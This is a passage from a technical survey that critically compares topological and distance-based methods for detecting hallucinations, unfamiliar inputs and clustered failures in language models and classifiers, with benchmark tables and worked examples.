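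The researchers tested transfer by choosing attention heads in Mistral-7B on one dataset and scoring answers from another. On the two summary datasets, the AUROC stayed within its normal variation, but it was already low. The heads may differ between models, so each new model needs its own selection. The method also requires access to the attention weights, and the researchers say they did not test it on larger or proprietary models.

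### HalluZig: following loops from layer to layer

TOHA examines each head's graph separately. In *HalluZig*, Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026) instead looked at how the graph changes from layer to layer. They averaged the heads in each layer and kept the strongest 10% of the links, which gave one graph per layer.

Ordinary persistent homology can't follow this sequence, because it requires links to be added and never removed, while attention links come and go between layers. Zigzag persistence allows both. Between each pair of neighbouring layers, HalluZig inserts a graph that contains the links of both:

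G₁ ⊆ G₁ ∪ G₂ ⊇ G₂ ⊆ G₂ ∪ G₃ ⊇ G₃ …

Suppose that tokens a, b and c form a triangle in layer 1, and b, c and d form one in layer 2. Each layer has one loop, so a simple count shows no change. The combined graph contains both triangles as separate loops, so zigzag persistence records that the first loop ended and another began. If a, b and c still formed a triangle in layer 2, it would record a single loop that survived. (These graphs have no filled triangles, so three links are enough for a loop.)

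HalluZig discards loops that last fewer than five layers and summarises the rest in one of three ways. The persistence image, a 32 × 32 heat map of where loops begin and end, usually worked best. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then classifies the response. Samaga and colleagues hypothesised that true statements produce stable loops and hallucinations produce many short-lived ones, but the experiments don't test this directly.

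### The spectral baseline and the HalluZig results

The strongest baseline in the HalluZig study is LapEigvals, a method Binkowski and colleagues introduced in 2025. It uses the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian

L = D − A

where A is the attention matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with a total weight for each token. In most graphs, these eigenvalues depend on the whole pattern of links. But tokens attend only to themselves and to earlier tokens, so A and L have nothing above the diagonal, and the eigenvalues of such a matrix are simply its diagonal entries. Each eigenvalue is therefore a token's total weight minus its attention to itself. Despite the name, the spectral features are a sorted list of simple sums.

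Samaga and colleagues report the best of several random seeds in their main results and the averages over five seeds in an appendix. Choosing the best run on the test data overstates performance, so the averages are more reliable. The table gives AUROCs for persistence images on two sets of factual questions.

| Model and dataset | Best run | Average of five runs | LapEigvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Open | 0.730 | 0.683 | 0.748 |
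| Llama-3.2-3B, NQ-Open | 0.712 | 0.673 | 0.693 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.733 | 0.659 | 0.589 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 0.641 | 0.621 | 0.539 |

On average, HalluZig did worse than LapEigvals on NQ-Open and better on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA result is uncertain because GPT-4o-mini labelled 711 answers as one class and 91 as the other. With a fifth of the data held out for testing, each AUROC depends on about 18 answers from the smaller class.

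HalluZig did better on FAVA, a set of passages in which people had marked the errors, averaging about 0.79 for each of three models. LLM-Check, a score based on tokens' attention to themselves, averaged 0.68 to 0.72. On news summaries from RAGTruth, HalluZig reached 0.73 to 0.74, compared with 0.54 to 0.60 for LLM-Check. Neither comparison included LapEigvals.

Text length might explain some of these results. In a graph with E links, V tokens and C connected pieces, the number of independent loops is E − V + C. A text of 200 tokens has 19,900 possible links. Keeping 10% of them gives 1,990 links and between 1,791 and 1,990 loops, whatever the attention pattern. At the same 10%, a text of 100 tokens has 495 links and at most 495 loops. The number of loops in a layer is mostly a measure of length. A longer text also has more chances to contain an error. How long the loops last depends on attention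 too, and a version of HalluZig that treated every layer separately had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) 12.78 points lower. But the study doesn't report how well length alone predicts the labels.

Length could also help explain why the classifiers transfer between models. When Samaga and colleagues trained a classifier on Vicuna-7B's graphs and applied it to Llama-3-8B's, it beat LLM-Check by 3%. A classifier trained on Llama-3-8B's graphs and applied to Vicuna-7B's beat it by 7%. FAVA's passages are fixed, so both models process the same texts, and each text has a similar length for both models.

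HalluZig reached over 98% of its final F1 score with only the first 70% of layers, and Samaga and colleagues suggest that hallucinations form relatively early in the model's reasoning. But the models in this experiment were only reading fixed passages, so the result shows when attention reveals an error already in the text and doesn't establish when a model makes an error while generating text.

HalluZig needs more labels than TOHA. The accuracies reported on FAVA imply 92 test passages, and so about 370 for training, and the researchers didn't try fewer. They also didn't test models above 13 billion parameters, train on one dataset and test on another, or compare HalluZig with a linear probe on hidden states or a distance-based score. They name computing time on long texts as its main limitation, although a faster algorithm exists for plain graphs, and warn that averaging the attention heads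 could hide a strong signal from a single head.

### CodeTD: the same divergence for generated code

Programs offer a cleaner test of a detector because researchers can run them to see whether they work. *CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) defines any program that fails its tests as a hallucination. Its detector predicts failure without running the program, which is useful when tests are missing, resource-intensive or unsafe.

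CodeTD calculates six numbers for every head. Two are the prompt–response divergence and its reverse, which sets the distances within the generated code to zero instead. Two more are the equivalent sums for loops. Such a loop leaves the prompt through one token, runs through the code and returns to the prompt at another, and it fills in once its tokens are closely linked to one another. The last two are the average attention that prompt tokens and code tokens pay to themselves, which involve no topology. XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, learns from all heads together. (One passage in the paper says that a low divergence means the code is detached from the prompt, but by the definition it is a high one.)

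The researchers tested ten models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters, all released by 2024. They kept all solutions to the same problem on the same side of each split. The table gives AUROCs in percent on two sets of short Python problems. The last column shows results for a version of TOHA with a trained classifier.

| Model | Benchmark | CodeTD | Self-attention only | LapEigvals | TOHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
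| StarCoder2-7B | HumanEval | 82.5 | 83.4 | 80.6 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | HumanEval | 86.4 | 84.2 | 81.7 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HumanEval | 81.6 | 80.0 | 78.4 | 77.5 |
| Magicoder-6.7B | HumanEval | 79.3 | 79.4 | 76.7 | 70.6 |
| StarCoder2-7B | MBPP | 81.4 | 80.1 | 79.3 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | MBPP | 81.2 | 81.0 | 77.6 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | MBPP | 80.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 73.0 |
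| Magicoder-6.7B | MBPP | 80.7 | 80.4 | 79.5 | 73.4 |

CodeTD beat LapEigvals in all eight rows, but average self-attention alone beat LapEigvals in seven. Adding the topological features raised the AUROC by only 1.1 points on average, while results typically varied by about 3 points between test folds. So most of CodeTD's lead over the spectral baseline comes from its two non-topological features. Topology helped somewhat more with smaller models, raising the score for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on HumanEval from 75.5 to 81.3.

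CodeTD scored between 68.4 and 83.7 on BigCodeBench, which has more realistic tasks, and beat LapEigvals for four of five models. The other baselines included program length, the average probability of the generated tokens and a classifier on embeddings from CodeT5, a separate model. The baselines did not include a probe on the code model's own hidden states or a distance-based score.

### Difficult problems and faulty programs

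Some of CodeTD's features measure the average self-attention of prompt tokens. These tokens come before the code and can't attend to it, so the features are the same for every solution to a problem and can't show which solutions are faulty. One such feature, taken from a single attention head, still predicted CodeLlama-7B's failures on HumanEval with an AUROC of 74.6%, which it could only do by separating hard problems from easy ones. Nine of the 15 strongest single features that Voronkova and colleagues list are of this kind. They note that these features work across several programming languages, but the tests in Java, Go, Rust and Lua are translations of the same HumanEval problems, so the hard problems are probably much the same.

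In a separate experiment, CodeTD also detected differences between solutions to the same problem. For each problem, the researchers picked the program with the best CodeTD score out of several. This raised DeepSeek-Coder's share of correct programs on HumanEval from 39.1% to 56.7%. The other models gained 1.8 to 14.7 points on HumanEval, and gains on MBPP ranged from 3.4 to 9.4 points. Problem difficulty can't explain these gains, because each choice was among programs for one problem.

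The researchers attribute failures to attention drifting away from the prompt. Their evidence is that masking half the tokens in the middle of each prompt reduced the share of correct programs from 25.9% to 15.0% for CodeLlama and from 34.8% to 19.5% for DeepSeek-Coder, with little change in syntax errors. But masking also removes information needed to solve the problem, so the programs would get worse even if attention played no special role.

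Another result is hard to reconcile with this explanation. CodeTD detected StarCoder2's faulty programs better from Magicoder's attention while reading them (91.7%) than from StarCoder2's own attention (82.5%). Detection seems to depend on how well the reading model understands the code, not on whether the writing model lost track of the prompt. If so, a stronger model could also check the program directly. On MBPP, asking DeepSeek-R1 for a yes-or-no verdict on DeepSeek-Coder's programs gave 89.9%, against 81.2% for CodeTD. Combining the two gave 93.2%, so the attention features still added some information.

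### Labels, transfer and long programs

CodeTD's classifier loses much of its accuracy on a new benchmark. When it was trained and tested on the same benchmark, its average AUROC for the five models of about 7 billion parameters was 83% on HumanEval and 82% on MBPP. A classifier trained on HumanEval averaged 70% on MBPP, and one trained on MBPP averaged 68% on HumanEval. The average probability of the generated tokens, which needs no training, scored 62% on MBPP and 68% on HumanEval. On HumanEval, the transferred classifier was therefore no better on average than this simple score, and for Magicoder it was much worse (56.9% against 69.8%).

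Topology may be more valuable for transfer between benchmarks than within a single benchmark. The topological features improved transfer by an average of 3.4 points over self-attention alone in the four models for which the researchers report both.

With a fifth of the training problems, CodeTD kept 90% to 93% of its full AUROC on HumanEval. That is about 26 problems, but each has 25 solutions, so training still used about 650 labelled programs. The percentages also overstate how much performance CodeTD kept, because random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. For StarCoder2 on BigCodeBench, the AUROC fell from 83.7% to 66.5%, losing about half of its advantage over chance.

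Calculating all the features nearly doubled the time per HumanEval problem, from 6.2 to 11.5 seconds, although 5% of the features were enough for about the same accuracy. Prompt length had no consistent effect on accuracy. On BigCodeBench, the AUROC for prompts over 500 tokens was lower than for prompts under 300 in two of the five models (0.56 against 0.72 for DeepSeek-Coder) and higher in the other three, though most estimates for long prompts are very uncertain. Very long sequences can take too much computation to process in one pass, and splitting them into chunks saves memory but loses some accuracy. Voronkova and colleagues also point out that CodeTD can't locate a bug, because it gives one score for the whole program.

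### Simpler and larger models of the same graph

Other recent detectors use attention graphs without persistent homology. In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) started from Forman–Ricci curvature, a measure of whether information has to pass through a bottleneck in a graph. The full calculation is slow, so they replaced it with features of each attention head that are faster to compute, including the total attention on a token's links, the entropy of the attention weights and average self-attention. A linear classifier on these features outperformed LapEigvals on TruthfulQA and NQ-Open. It was weakest on Qwen3-32B, the largest model and the only one they describe as reasoning-oriented.

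The analysis also suggests why a detector might not transfer between models. Attention was more spread out in hallucinated answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but not in those from Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, where tokens attended more to themselves. A rule fitted to one pair of models could therefore mistake hallucinated answers for correct ones, and vice versa, in the other pair.

In *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) train a graph neural network on the attention graph, with the language model's activations as additional features. They prove that this network can reproduce earlier attention-based scores, and it consistently outperformed other leading methods in their experiments. Such a network would be a demanding baseline for any fixed topological summary because it learns from the whole graph.

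### The shape of reasoning chains

In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also applied persistent homology to a model's written reasoning. They used a text embedding to turn each reasoning step into a point, then computed H0 and H1 for the resulting cloud. They compared three ways of prompting a model: a single chain of steps, a branching tree, and a graph whose branches can rejoin.

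On GSM8K, accuracy was 67.0% for chains, 75.5% for trees and 79.0% for graphs, and the average number of loops was 0.08, 0.27 and 0.70. The order was the same on two other datasets. But the three methods differ in much more than the shape of their reasoning, including how many alternatives the model explores. The researchers also added coordinates to each point for its place in the chain, tree or graph, so some of the difference in shape comes from this encoding.

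Li and colleagues don't predict whether an individual answer is correct, and they report no AUROC. Within each method, accuracy correlated positively with the number of topological features across everything the model explored, but negatively with the number along the final path alone. They also found loops less predictive of accuracy than the number of tokens or the time taken, so a detector built on these features would first have to outperform a token count.

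## Distance-based detectors and ordinary clustering on the same tasks

When a new input is far enough from the training data, the only H0 lifetime it adds is its distance to the nearest training point. Detectors that use such distances directly are simpler than topological ones, and researchers have tested them on much larger benchmarks. The two standard distance-based detectors are the Mahalanobis score and the k-nearest-neighbour score. For grouping errors, the equivalent baseline is ordinary clustering.

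### The two standard scores

The Mahalanobis score treats each class as a cloud with a centre and a typical spread in every direction. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, give the usual formula for the squared distance between an input x and class c:

d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Here φ(x) is the input's activation vector, usually from the last hidden layer, and μ_c is the average vector for the training inputs in class c. The covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, describes how training activations vary around their class averages. The score is the smallest d_c(x) over the classes, so an input counts as familiar if its activation vector is close to at least one class average.

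Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ adjusts for how much the training data vary in each direction. Suppose one class has its mean at (0, 0), variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation between the coordinates. The squared distance of the point (3, 0) is 3²/4 = 2.25, so its distance is 1.5. The squared distance of (0, 2) is 2²/0.25 = 16, so its distance is 4. The point (0, 2) is nearer the mean in Euclidean distance but more unusual, because the training data hardly vary in that direction.

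The k-nearest-neighbour score doesn't assume any particular shape. It stores training activations and averages the distances from a new input to the k closest ones:

s_k(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖z(x) − zᵢ‖

*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) describes a version in which z(x) is the activation vector scaled to length 1 and the zᵢ are its k nearest training vectors, scaled the same way.

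The Mahalanobis score requires class labels for the training data but stores only the class means and one covariance matrix. The nearest-neighbour score requires no labels, but it must keep a reference set of training activations and search it for every new input.

### A ring of training points

The choice of distance can matter a lot when the training data has a hole. Suppose 12 training points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Their mean is the centre of the circle, and each coordinate has a variance of 0.5. The table gives both distances for three new points, and its last column gives the scale at which the ring's H1 loop disappears once that point is added to the cloud.

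| New point | Mahalanobis distance, one Gaussian | Distance to nearest training point | Scale at which the loop disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| on the circle, midway between two training points | 1.41 | 0.26 | 1.73 |
| the centre | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| outside, at twice the radius, directly beyond a training point | 2.83 | 1.00 | 1.73 |

A single Gaussian rates the centre as the most typical point, even though no training data lie near it. The nearest-neighbour distance is 1 for both the centre and the outside point, so a detector based on it flags both. A hole can therefore cause a detector to fail, but a simple distance is enough to detect the problem.

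In this example, persistent homology distinguishes a point inside the hole from one outside the data, which the nearest-neighbour distance can't do alone. The loop forms at a scale of 0.52 and normally disappears at 1.73. Adding the centre makes it disappear at 1, because at that scale the centre has an edge to every training point and triangles fill the ring. Adding the outside point changes neither scale. However, a detector of unfamiliar inputs doesn't need this distinction, and the two distances together also provide it here, since only the centre combines a low Mahalanobis distance with a high nearest-neighbour distance.

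The Gaussian's error also depends on all 12 points belonging to one class. If they form four classes of three neighbouring points, the centre's Mahalanobis distance rises to 3.1, while no training point's distance exceeds 1.7. A hole within a class is therefore a more serious problem for this detector than holes between classes, which may do little harm.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise between the two scores. The method clusters the training inputs within each class and records the minimum and maximum of every monitored activation in each cluster. A new input's score is the number of its activations that fall outside these limits for the best-fitting cluster of its predicted class. One box around the whole ring would contain the centre, which would score 0. With a separate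 box for each group of three points, the centre falls outside one limit of every box.

### Benchmark results in 2025 and 2026

Kim and Yoon compared 17 detectors on OpenOOD v1.5, a standard benchmark that tests image classifiers on several collections of unfamiliar photographs. The table gives AUROCs in percent for five of them, with ImageNet results averaged over three networks. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar images that each detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

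| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | ImageNet, unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (highest class probability) | 89.9 | 78.7 | 80.8 | 66.4% |
| k nearest neighbours | 91.8 | 78.4 | 83.4 | 63.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 88.1 | 66.9 | 80.2 | 62.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 90.8 | 82.8 | 87.8 | 47.4% |
| MahaVar | 91.1 | 83.8 | 88.6 | 44.7% |

The original Mahalanobis score did worse than plain confidence on all three AUROCs. Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ differs only in scaling every activation vector to length 1 before computing the means and the covariance, and this raised the ImageNet AUROC by 7.5 points. The length of activation vectors can therefore greatly affect distances, which is one more reason to want the same control in Datta and colleagues' study of H0 lifetimes.

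MahaVar also uses the distances to the other classes. A familiar image is usually close to one class and far from the rest, so its distances vary a lot from class to class. An unfamiliar image is more often moderately far from all of them. MahaVar's familiarity score is

S(x) = −min d_c(x) + α Var_c[d_c(x)]

where α is a small weight. Suppose that one image has squared distances of 4, 10, 10 and 10 from four classes, and another has 4, 6, 6 and 6. The nearest class is equally close to both. But the variance is 6.75 for the image with the larger distances and 0.75 for the other, so with α = 0.1 their familiarity scores are −3.3 and −3.9.

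Kim and Yoon justify this with neural collapse, the tendency of heavily trained classifiers to pack each class tightly around its mean and to space the means evenly. If the collapse were complete, a familiar image would be at squared distance 0 from its own class and K² from each of the other C − 1 classes, where K is the distance between means. The variance would be (C − 1)K⁴/C². Evenly spacing 1,000 class means requires at least 999 dimensions, and ViT-B, one of the three ImageNet networks, has only 768. MahaVar improved on Mahalanobis++ by 0.3 points for ViT-B and by 1.2 for each of the other two.

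The variance is useful only as an addition, because by itself it reached an AUROC of 59.9% on ImageNet. Kim and Yoon chose α using validation images that included unfamiliar ones. On ResNet-50, increasing α from its best value of 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the validation AUROC from 92.8% to 89.3%. A team that doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect can't tune α this way, although a variant without α did about as well on ResNet-50.

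Results also varied widely around these averages, depending on the dataset and the network. MahaVar's AUROC was 96.8% on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, but only 73.0% on SSB-Hard, which contains images much closer to the training classes. At the same threshold, MahaVar accepted 76% of the SSB-Hard images as familiar. ASH-S, a method that prunes and rescales activations, was among the best on ResNet-50 but fell to about 23% on both transformer networks, far below chance.

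None of the 17 detectors is topological, so the benchmark doesn't show how a topological score would rank. In its results, using only a variance to account for classes beyond the nearest one can improve a distance score by about a point.

Distances can also reflect differences that don't affect the model's answer. The last hidden layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations, and a classifier for ImageNet turns them into 1,000 class scores. At least 1,048 independent directions in that layer therefore don't affect the scores. Zöngür and colleagues found that directions with little effect on a classifier's output were better than the full activations at revealing very unfamiliar images. This helps OOD detection but complicates failure prediction, since an input can be far from the training data in a direction that doesn't affect the scores and still get the same answer as a familiar one.

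### Surveillance video and brain recordings

Good benchmark results don't guarantee that a distance will work elsewhere. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) tested both scores on surveillance video. The task was to find anomalous frames, such as those showing a bicycle on a footpath, after training only on normal footage. Four general-purpose image networks converted the frames to activations. The nearest-neighbour score was one minus the average cosine similarity to the five closest training frames. For vectors of length 1, this picks the same neighbours as ordinary distance, because squared distance equals 2(1 − cosine similarity). The Mahalanobis score used a single Gaussian for all the normal footage.

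The table gives average AUROCs over the four networks and three datasets.

| Score | Same dataset | New dataset | Worst result on a new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.707 | 0.505 | 0.374 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.704 | 0.497 | 0.354 |

Both scores fell to chance when the training and test footage came from different datasets. DINOv2 had the best results on familiar scenes but also the largest drop on new ones. Even the results on familiar scenes weren't good enough for practical use. At a threshold that caught 90% of anomalous frames, the median detector raised about 26,000 false alarms an hour on footage with 36,000 frames an hour.

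A likely reason for the collapse is that everything in a new scene is far from the old footage. An empty footpath filmed by a different camera may look as unfamiliar as a bicycle, so ranking frames by distance no longer separates normal frames from anomalous ones. The scores might still correctly indicate that the scene as a whole is unfamiliar, but Rashidi's AUROCs don't measure this because they only compare frames from the same dataset.

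Switching between a local and a global distance changed the average on new datasets by less than a point, and Rashidi attributes the failure to the activations rather than the score. If so, a topological summary of the same activations would probably fail too, unless it captured information that both distances missed.

Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, found a different kind of failure in EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. They trained a network to classify recordings as normal or abnormal, then altered the test recordings in ways that might happen by accident in a hospital. The table gives AUROCs for telling altered recordings from the originals. Each is for the strongest setting of the alteration, except that the change of reference uses the bipolar scheme, in which each channel is the difference between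 two electrodes. SITN, the strongest detector overall, uses a separate model that generates recordings from random noise. It converts each recording back into noise and checks whether the result looks like the random noise the model starts from.

| Alteration | Mahalanobis | Confidence | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sampling rate | 0.654 | 0.383 | 0.989 |
| Channels in the wrong order | 0.775 | 0.526 | 0.942 |
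| Different reference electrodes | 0.786 | 0.752 | 0.996 |
| Slow activity filtered out | 0.285 | 0.446 | 0.872 |
| Fast activity filtered out | 0.541 | 0.511 | 0.990 |

The Mahalanobis score detected some alterations moderately well, but it was much worse than guessing when the filter removed slow activity. On a second dataset, its AUROC for this alteration was 0.153. The filtered recordings were usually closer to a class mean than ordinary recordings. Perhaps they produced weaker activations that fell between the usual extremes, like the centre of the ring, but the experiments don't test this. Bomatter and Gouk used the original Mahalanobis score and didn't try nearest neighbours, which would have been a useful check.

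They also measured how much each detector improved the accuracy of the network's answers. In the next table, the mixed set contains the original recordings and copies with the wrong sampling rate. Each cell gives the share of recordings the network still answered and its accuracy on them.

| Recordings rejected by | Original recordings | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 100%, accuracy 80.5% | 100%, accuracy 67.5% |
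| SITN | 98.5%, accuracy 80.8% | 49.5%, accuracy 80.7% |
| confidence | 88.1%, accuracy 83.8% | 89.2%, accuracy 69.3% |
| either | 86.9%, accuracy 84.1% | 43.7%, accuracy 84.1% |

The baseline figures imply an accuracy of about 54.5% on the altered copies, close to guessing. SITN removed most of the altered copies but hardly improved accuracy on the original recordings. Confidence identified difficult ordinary cases but missed most of the altered copies. This supports Guérin and colleagues' distinction between OOD detection and failure prediction, and suggests using a separate method for each.

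### Prediction from Mapper neighbourhoods

Topology might still help by choosing better neighbours. The clearest attempt is *MAPLE*, which predicts an outcome from the members of Mapper clusters near a new point. It works as follows:

1. The lens is a weighted sum of the predictors, fitted on the training data to separate the outcomes.
2. The intervals each contain the same number of training points, and neighbouring intervals share half of them.
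3. Hierarchical clustering divides the points in each interval into groups.
4. For a new point, MAPLE finds the intervals that contain its lens value and the closest cluster in each. It pools the members of these clusters and averages their outcomes, with weights proportional to 1/distance².

The researchers choose the number of intervals l and the number of points S in each by minimising

ρ/S + (1 − ρ)/l⁴

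The term with S penalises noisy averages over few points, and the term with l penalises intervals that are too wide. The best choice is l = (8n(1 − ρ)/ρ)^(1/5) and S = 2n/(l + 1), where n is the number of training points and cross-validation selects ρ. With n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5, this gives about six intervals of roughly 286 points each. This is more principled than trying several Mapper settings and keeping the most attractive graph.

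MAPLE's weights make it similar to an ordinary nearest-neighbour method. Training points at distances of 1, 2 and 5 get weights in the ratio 1 : 0.25 : 0.04, so the closest points dominate, whatever the shape of the neighbourhood. A nearest-neighbour method would therefore be the natural baseline, but the main comparisons are with regression and random forests.

The table shows results on two medical datasets, one of Parkinson's disease stage in 673 people and one of brain tumour grade in 667. The measure is weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalises large mistakes more than small ones. Standard errors were between 0.012 and 0.021.

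| Method | Parkinson's stage | Tumour grade |
|---|---|---|
| MAPLE, median category | 0.735 | 0.835 |
| MAPLE, most likely category | 0.690 | 0.835 |
| Multinomial regression | 0.697 | 0.820 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.675 | 0.803 |
| Random forest | 0.680 | 0.821 |
| Ordinal random forest | 0.696 | 0.825 |

Both versions of MAPLE use the same neighbourhoods and estimated probabilities, and differ only in whether they predict the median category or the most likely one. MAPLE's lead on the Parkinson's data disappears when it predicts the most likely category, so the lead seems to come from the decision rule and not from the Mapper neighbourhoods. Every method also used the four predictors selected by MAPLE's own importance measure, which may have favoured MAPLE. On the tumour data, MAPLE's lead is smaller than one standard error.

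Simulations give somewhat better evidence. When the relationship between predictors and outcome differed between branches of the data, MAPLE scored 0.785 with 500 points and moderate noise, and a random forest scored 0.728. When the same relationship held throughout the data, ordinal regression scored 0.841 and MAPLE 0.820. But the researchers designed the branched data to suit local methods, so a nearest-neighbour method might also have done well on them.

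Widening the neighbourhood to include clusters one link away in the Mapper graph gave no consistent improvement. This counts against the idea that links between clusters help with prediction, and those links are a large part of what distinguishes Mapper from ordinary clustering. None of these experiments used neural activations.

### Hidden failures in prompt space

A language model can pass a short test on a prompt that it sometimes fails. If it fails each attempt with probability p, the chance of no failures in N attempts is (1 − p)^N. At p = 2%, this is 90% for five attempts and 5% for 150.

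Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tried to predict which prompts have such hidden failures. They ran 5,694 safety-test prompts five times each on two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, and counted a harmful response or an inadequate refusal as a failure. They then ranked the prompts that had passed all five attempts and checked the ranking against a separate run of 150 attempts per prompt. For Qwen, 4,923 prompts had passed all five attempts, and 790 of them (16.0%) had hidden failures.

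The 66 features were calculated from the prompts' positions and from a graph that links each prompt to its 20 nearest neighbours by embedding. Some are called "topology" features, such as the number of links and PageRank, a measure of how central a prompt is, but these are ordinary graph statistics and don't involve persistent homology.

The table shows how much more common hidden failures were in the top-ranked 10% of prompts than among all prompts that had passed. XGBoost learned the rankings in the rows that list features, and simple rules produced the rankings in the two rows on nearest prompts.

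| Ranking based on | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding and text features | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| Embedding, text, benchmark categories and graph features | 2.50 | 2.06 |
| Embedding only | 2.44 | 1.73 |
| Average similarity to the five nearest failed prompts | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Share of failed prompts among the 20 nearest | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| All 66 graph features | 2.24 | 1.26 |
| "Topology" features only | 1.91 | 1.36 |

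The graph features contain some information about failure, but less than the embedding they come from. Adding them and the benchmark categories to the embedding and text features didn't help for Qwen. For Gemma, it raised the number of hidden failures found among 561 prompts from 40 to 44, a difference that could easily be chance. Broadwater and Broadwater didn't add the graph features without the categories, so even this small gain may have come from the categories alone.

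Counting failures among the 20 nearest prompts worked almost as well as the trained models. The researchers kept all prompts with the same intent on the same side of each split, so matches between different versions of one request can't explain the result. This is good evidence that these models' failures cluster in embedding space.

For Qwen, the top-ranked 10% had a coverage of 0.25 and an error ratio of 0.69, above Stringham and colleagues' threshold of 0.5. For Gemma, the error ratio was only 0.08, because hidden failures were much rarer. The labels were also imperfect, since a human reviewer agreed with the automated judge on 80% of 200 sampled responses.

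### Grouping errors by ordinary clustering

Nguyen and Nguyen (2023), in *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, define groups of errors with a mutual-nearest-neighbour graph. They link two images if each is among the other's k nearest neighbours in activation space. After removing the images the classifier got right, they count every connected piece with at least M images as a failure pattern.

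On the ten points used to illustrate Mapper, k = 2 and M = 2 give {f, g} and {i, j}, the same two groups of failures that Mapper found. This method needs no lens or intervals. Like H0, it records which points are connected, but for one value of k rather than over a range of scales.

Nguyen and Nguyen wanted to find such patterns without labelling the whole dataset. Their algorithm selects 25 images at a time for people to label. It uses the images already labelled to estimate where errors are likely, and balances checking those areas against exploring new ones.

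Over 15 image datasets, the best versions of the algorithm found the first failure pattern after people had labelled 11% of the images on average. Random selection needed 33%, and two active-learning methods, which normally choose images to label in order to improve a model, needed 40% and 44%. The test favours the algorithm somewhat, because the algorithm assumes that nearby images fail together and the definition of a failure pattern also depends on distance.

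Connected errors may still have nothing in common that a person would recognise. This kind of search is generally called slice discovery, and it usually requires that the model does badly on a slice and that an expert can recognise what the slice's members share. Labels are enough to check the first condition, but the second is a matter of judgement. d'Eon and colleagues' adjustable ball has this problem, and so does any Mapper node.

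For language models, *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) changes the embedding to make the groups more meaningful. Embedding the question alone tends to group errors by subject, so misread instructions and arithmetic slips may end up together if both occur in algebra problems. ProbeLLM has GPT-5.2 compare each wrong answer with the reference answer and describe the mistake, then embeds the question and description together.

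HDBSCAN, a density-based clustering method, groups the results and sets outliers aside. It is closely related to H0 persistence because it builds a minimum spanning tree from distances adjusted for local density and favours clusters that last over a wide range of scales. The distinction between topological and ordinary clustering is therefore not sharp.

To describe a cluster, ProbeLLM selects a few failures near its centre and several near its edge. It pairs each edge failure with the most similar question that the model answered correctly, and gives all of these to a language model. Stringham and colleagues' procedure used only the wrong answers. Adding correctly answered questions for contrast is sensible, and would work equally well with Mapper nodes.

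ProbeLLM also generates new questions instead of using a fixed test set. Its tree search explores both new topics and small variations on questions that have already caused errors, and it uses web searches or code to verify the reference answers. When the search started from MMLU questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 38% of the generated questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 68%. The search is designed to find questions the models fail, so these aren't ordinary error rates. The method groups known errors, but it can't directly place a new question in a group because the embedding includes a description of the model's mistake, which isn't available until the model has answered.

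### Comparison by task

The table lists the main topological methods alongside simpler ones. Its last column gives the closest available comparison between the two on the same features. Few such comparisons exist, and their results are mixed.

| Task | Method | Input needed | Labels needed | Direct comparison on the same features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group errors | Mapper with an error lens (Carlsson and colleagues) | activations | right answers | none with ordinary clustering |
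| Group errors | Mapper on embeddings (Stringham and colleagues) | question embeddings | right answers | none that changes only the grouping |
| Group errors | Mutual nearest neighbours (Nguyen and Nguyen) | activations | right answers, for a selected part of the data | none known with Mapper |
| Group errors | HDBSCAN (Huang and colleagues) | embeddings of questions and mistakes | reference answers | none known with Mapper |
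| Predict failure | GTDA's error estimate | activations and class probabilities | training labels | none with label spreading on the original graph |
| Predict failure | CodeTD | attention weights | test results for other programs | topology added 1.1 AUROC points to average self-attention |
| Predict failure | Line between average activations (Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues) | activations | right and wrong answers | none known with a topological score |
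| Predict failure | Failures among the nearest prompts (Broadwater and Broadwater) | prompt embeddings | test results for other prompts | better than graph statistics alone; no test of persistent homology |
| Predict accuracy under shift | H0 lifetimes within classes (Hazratian and Zia) | activations | class labels | correlation of −0.70, against −0.91 for average vector length |
| Detect unfamiliar batches | Average H0 lifetime (Datta and colleagues) | activations | none | none with a distance-based detector |
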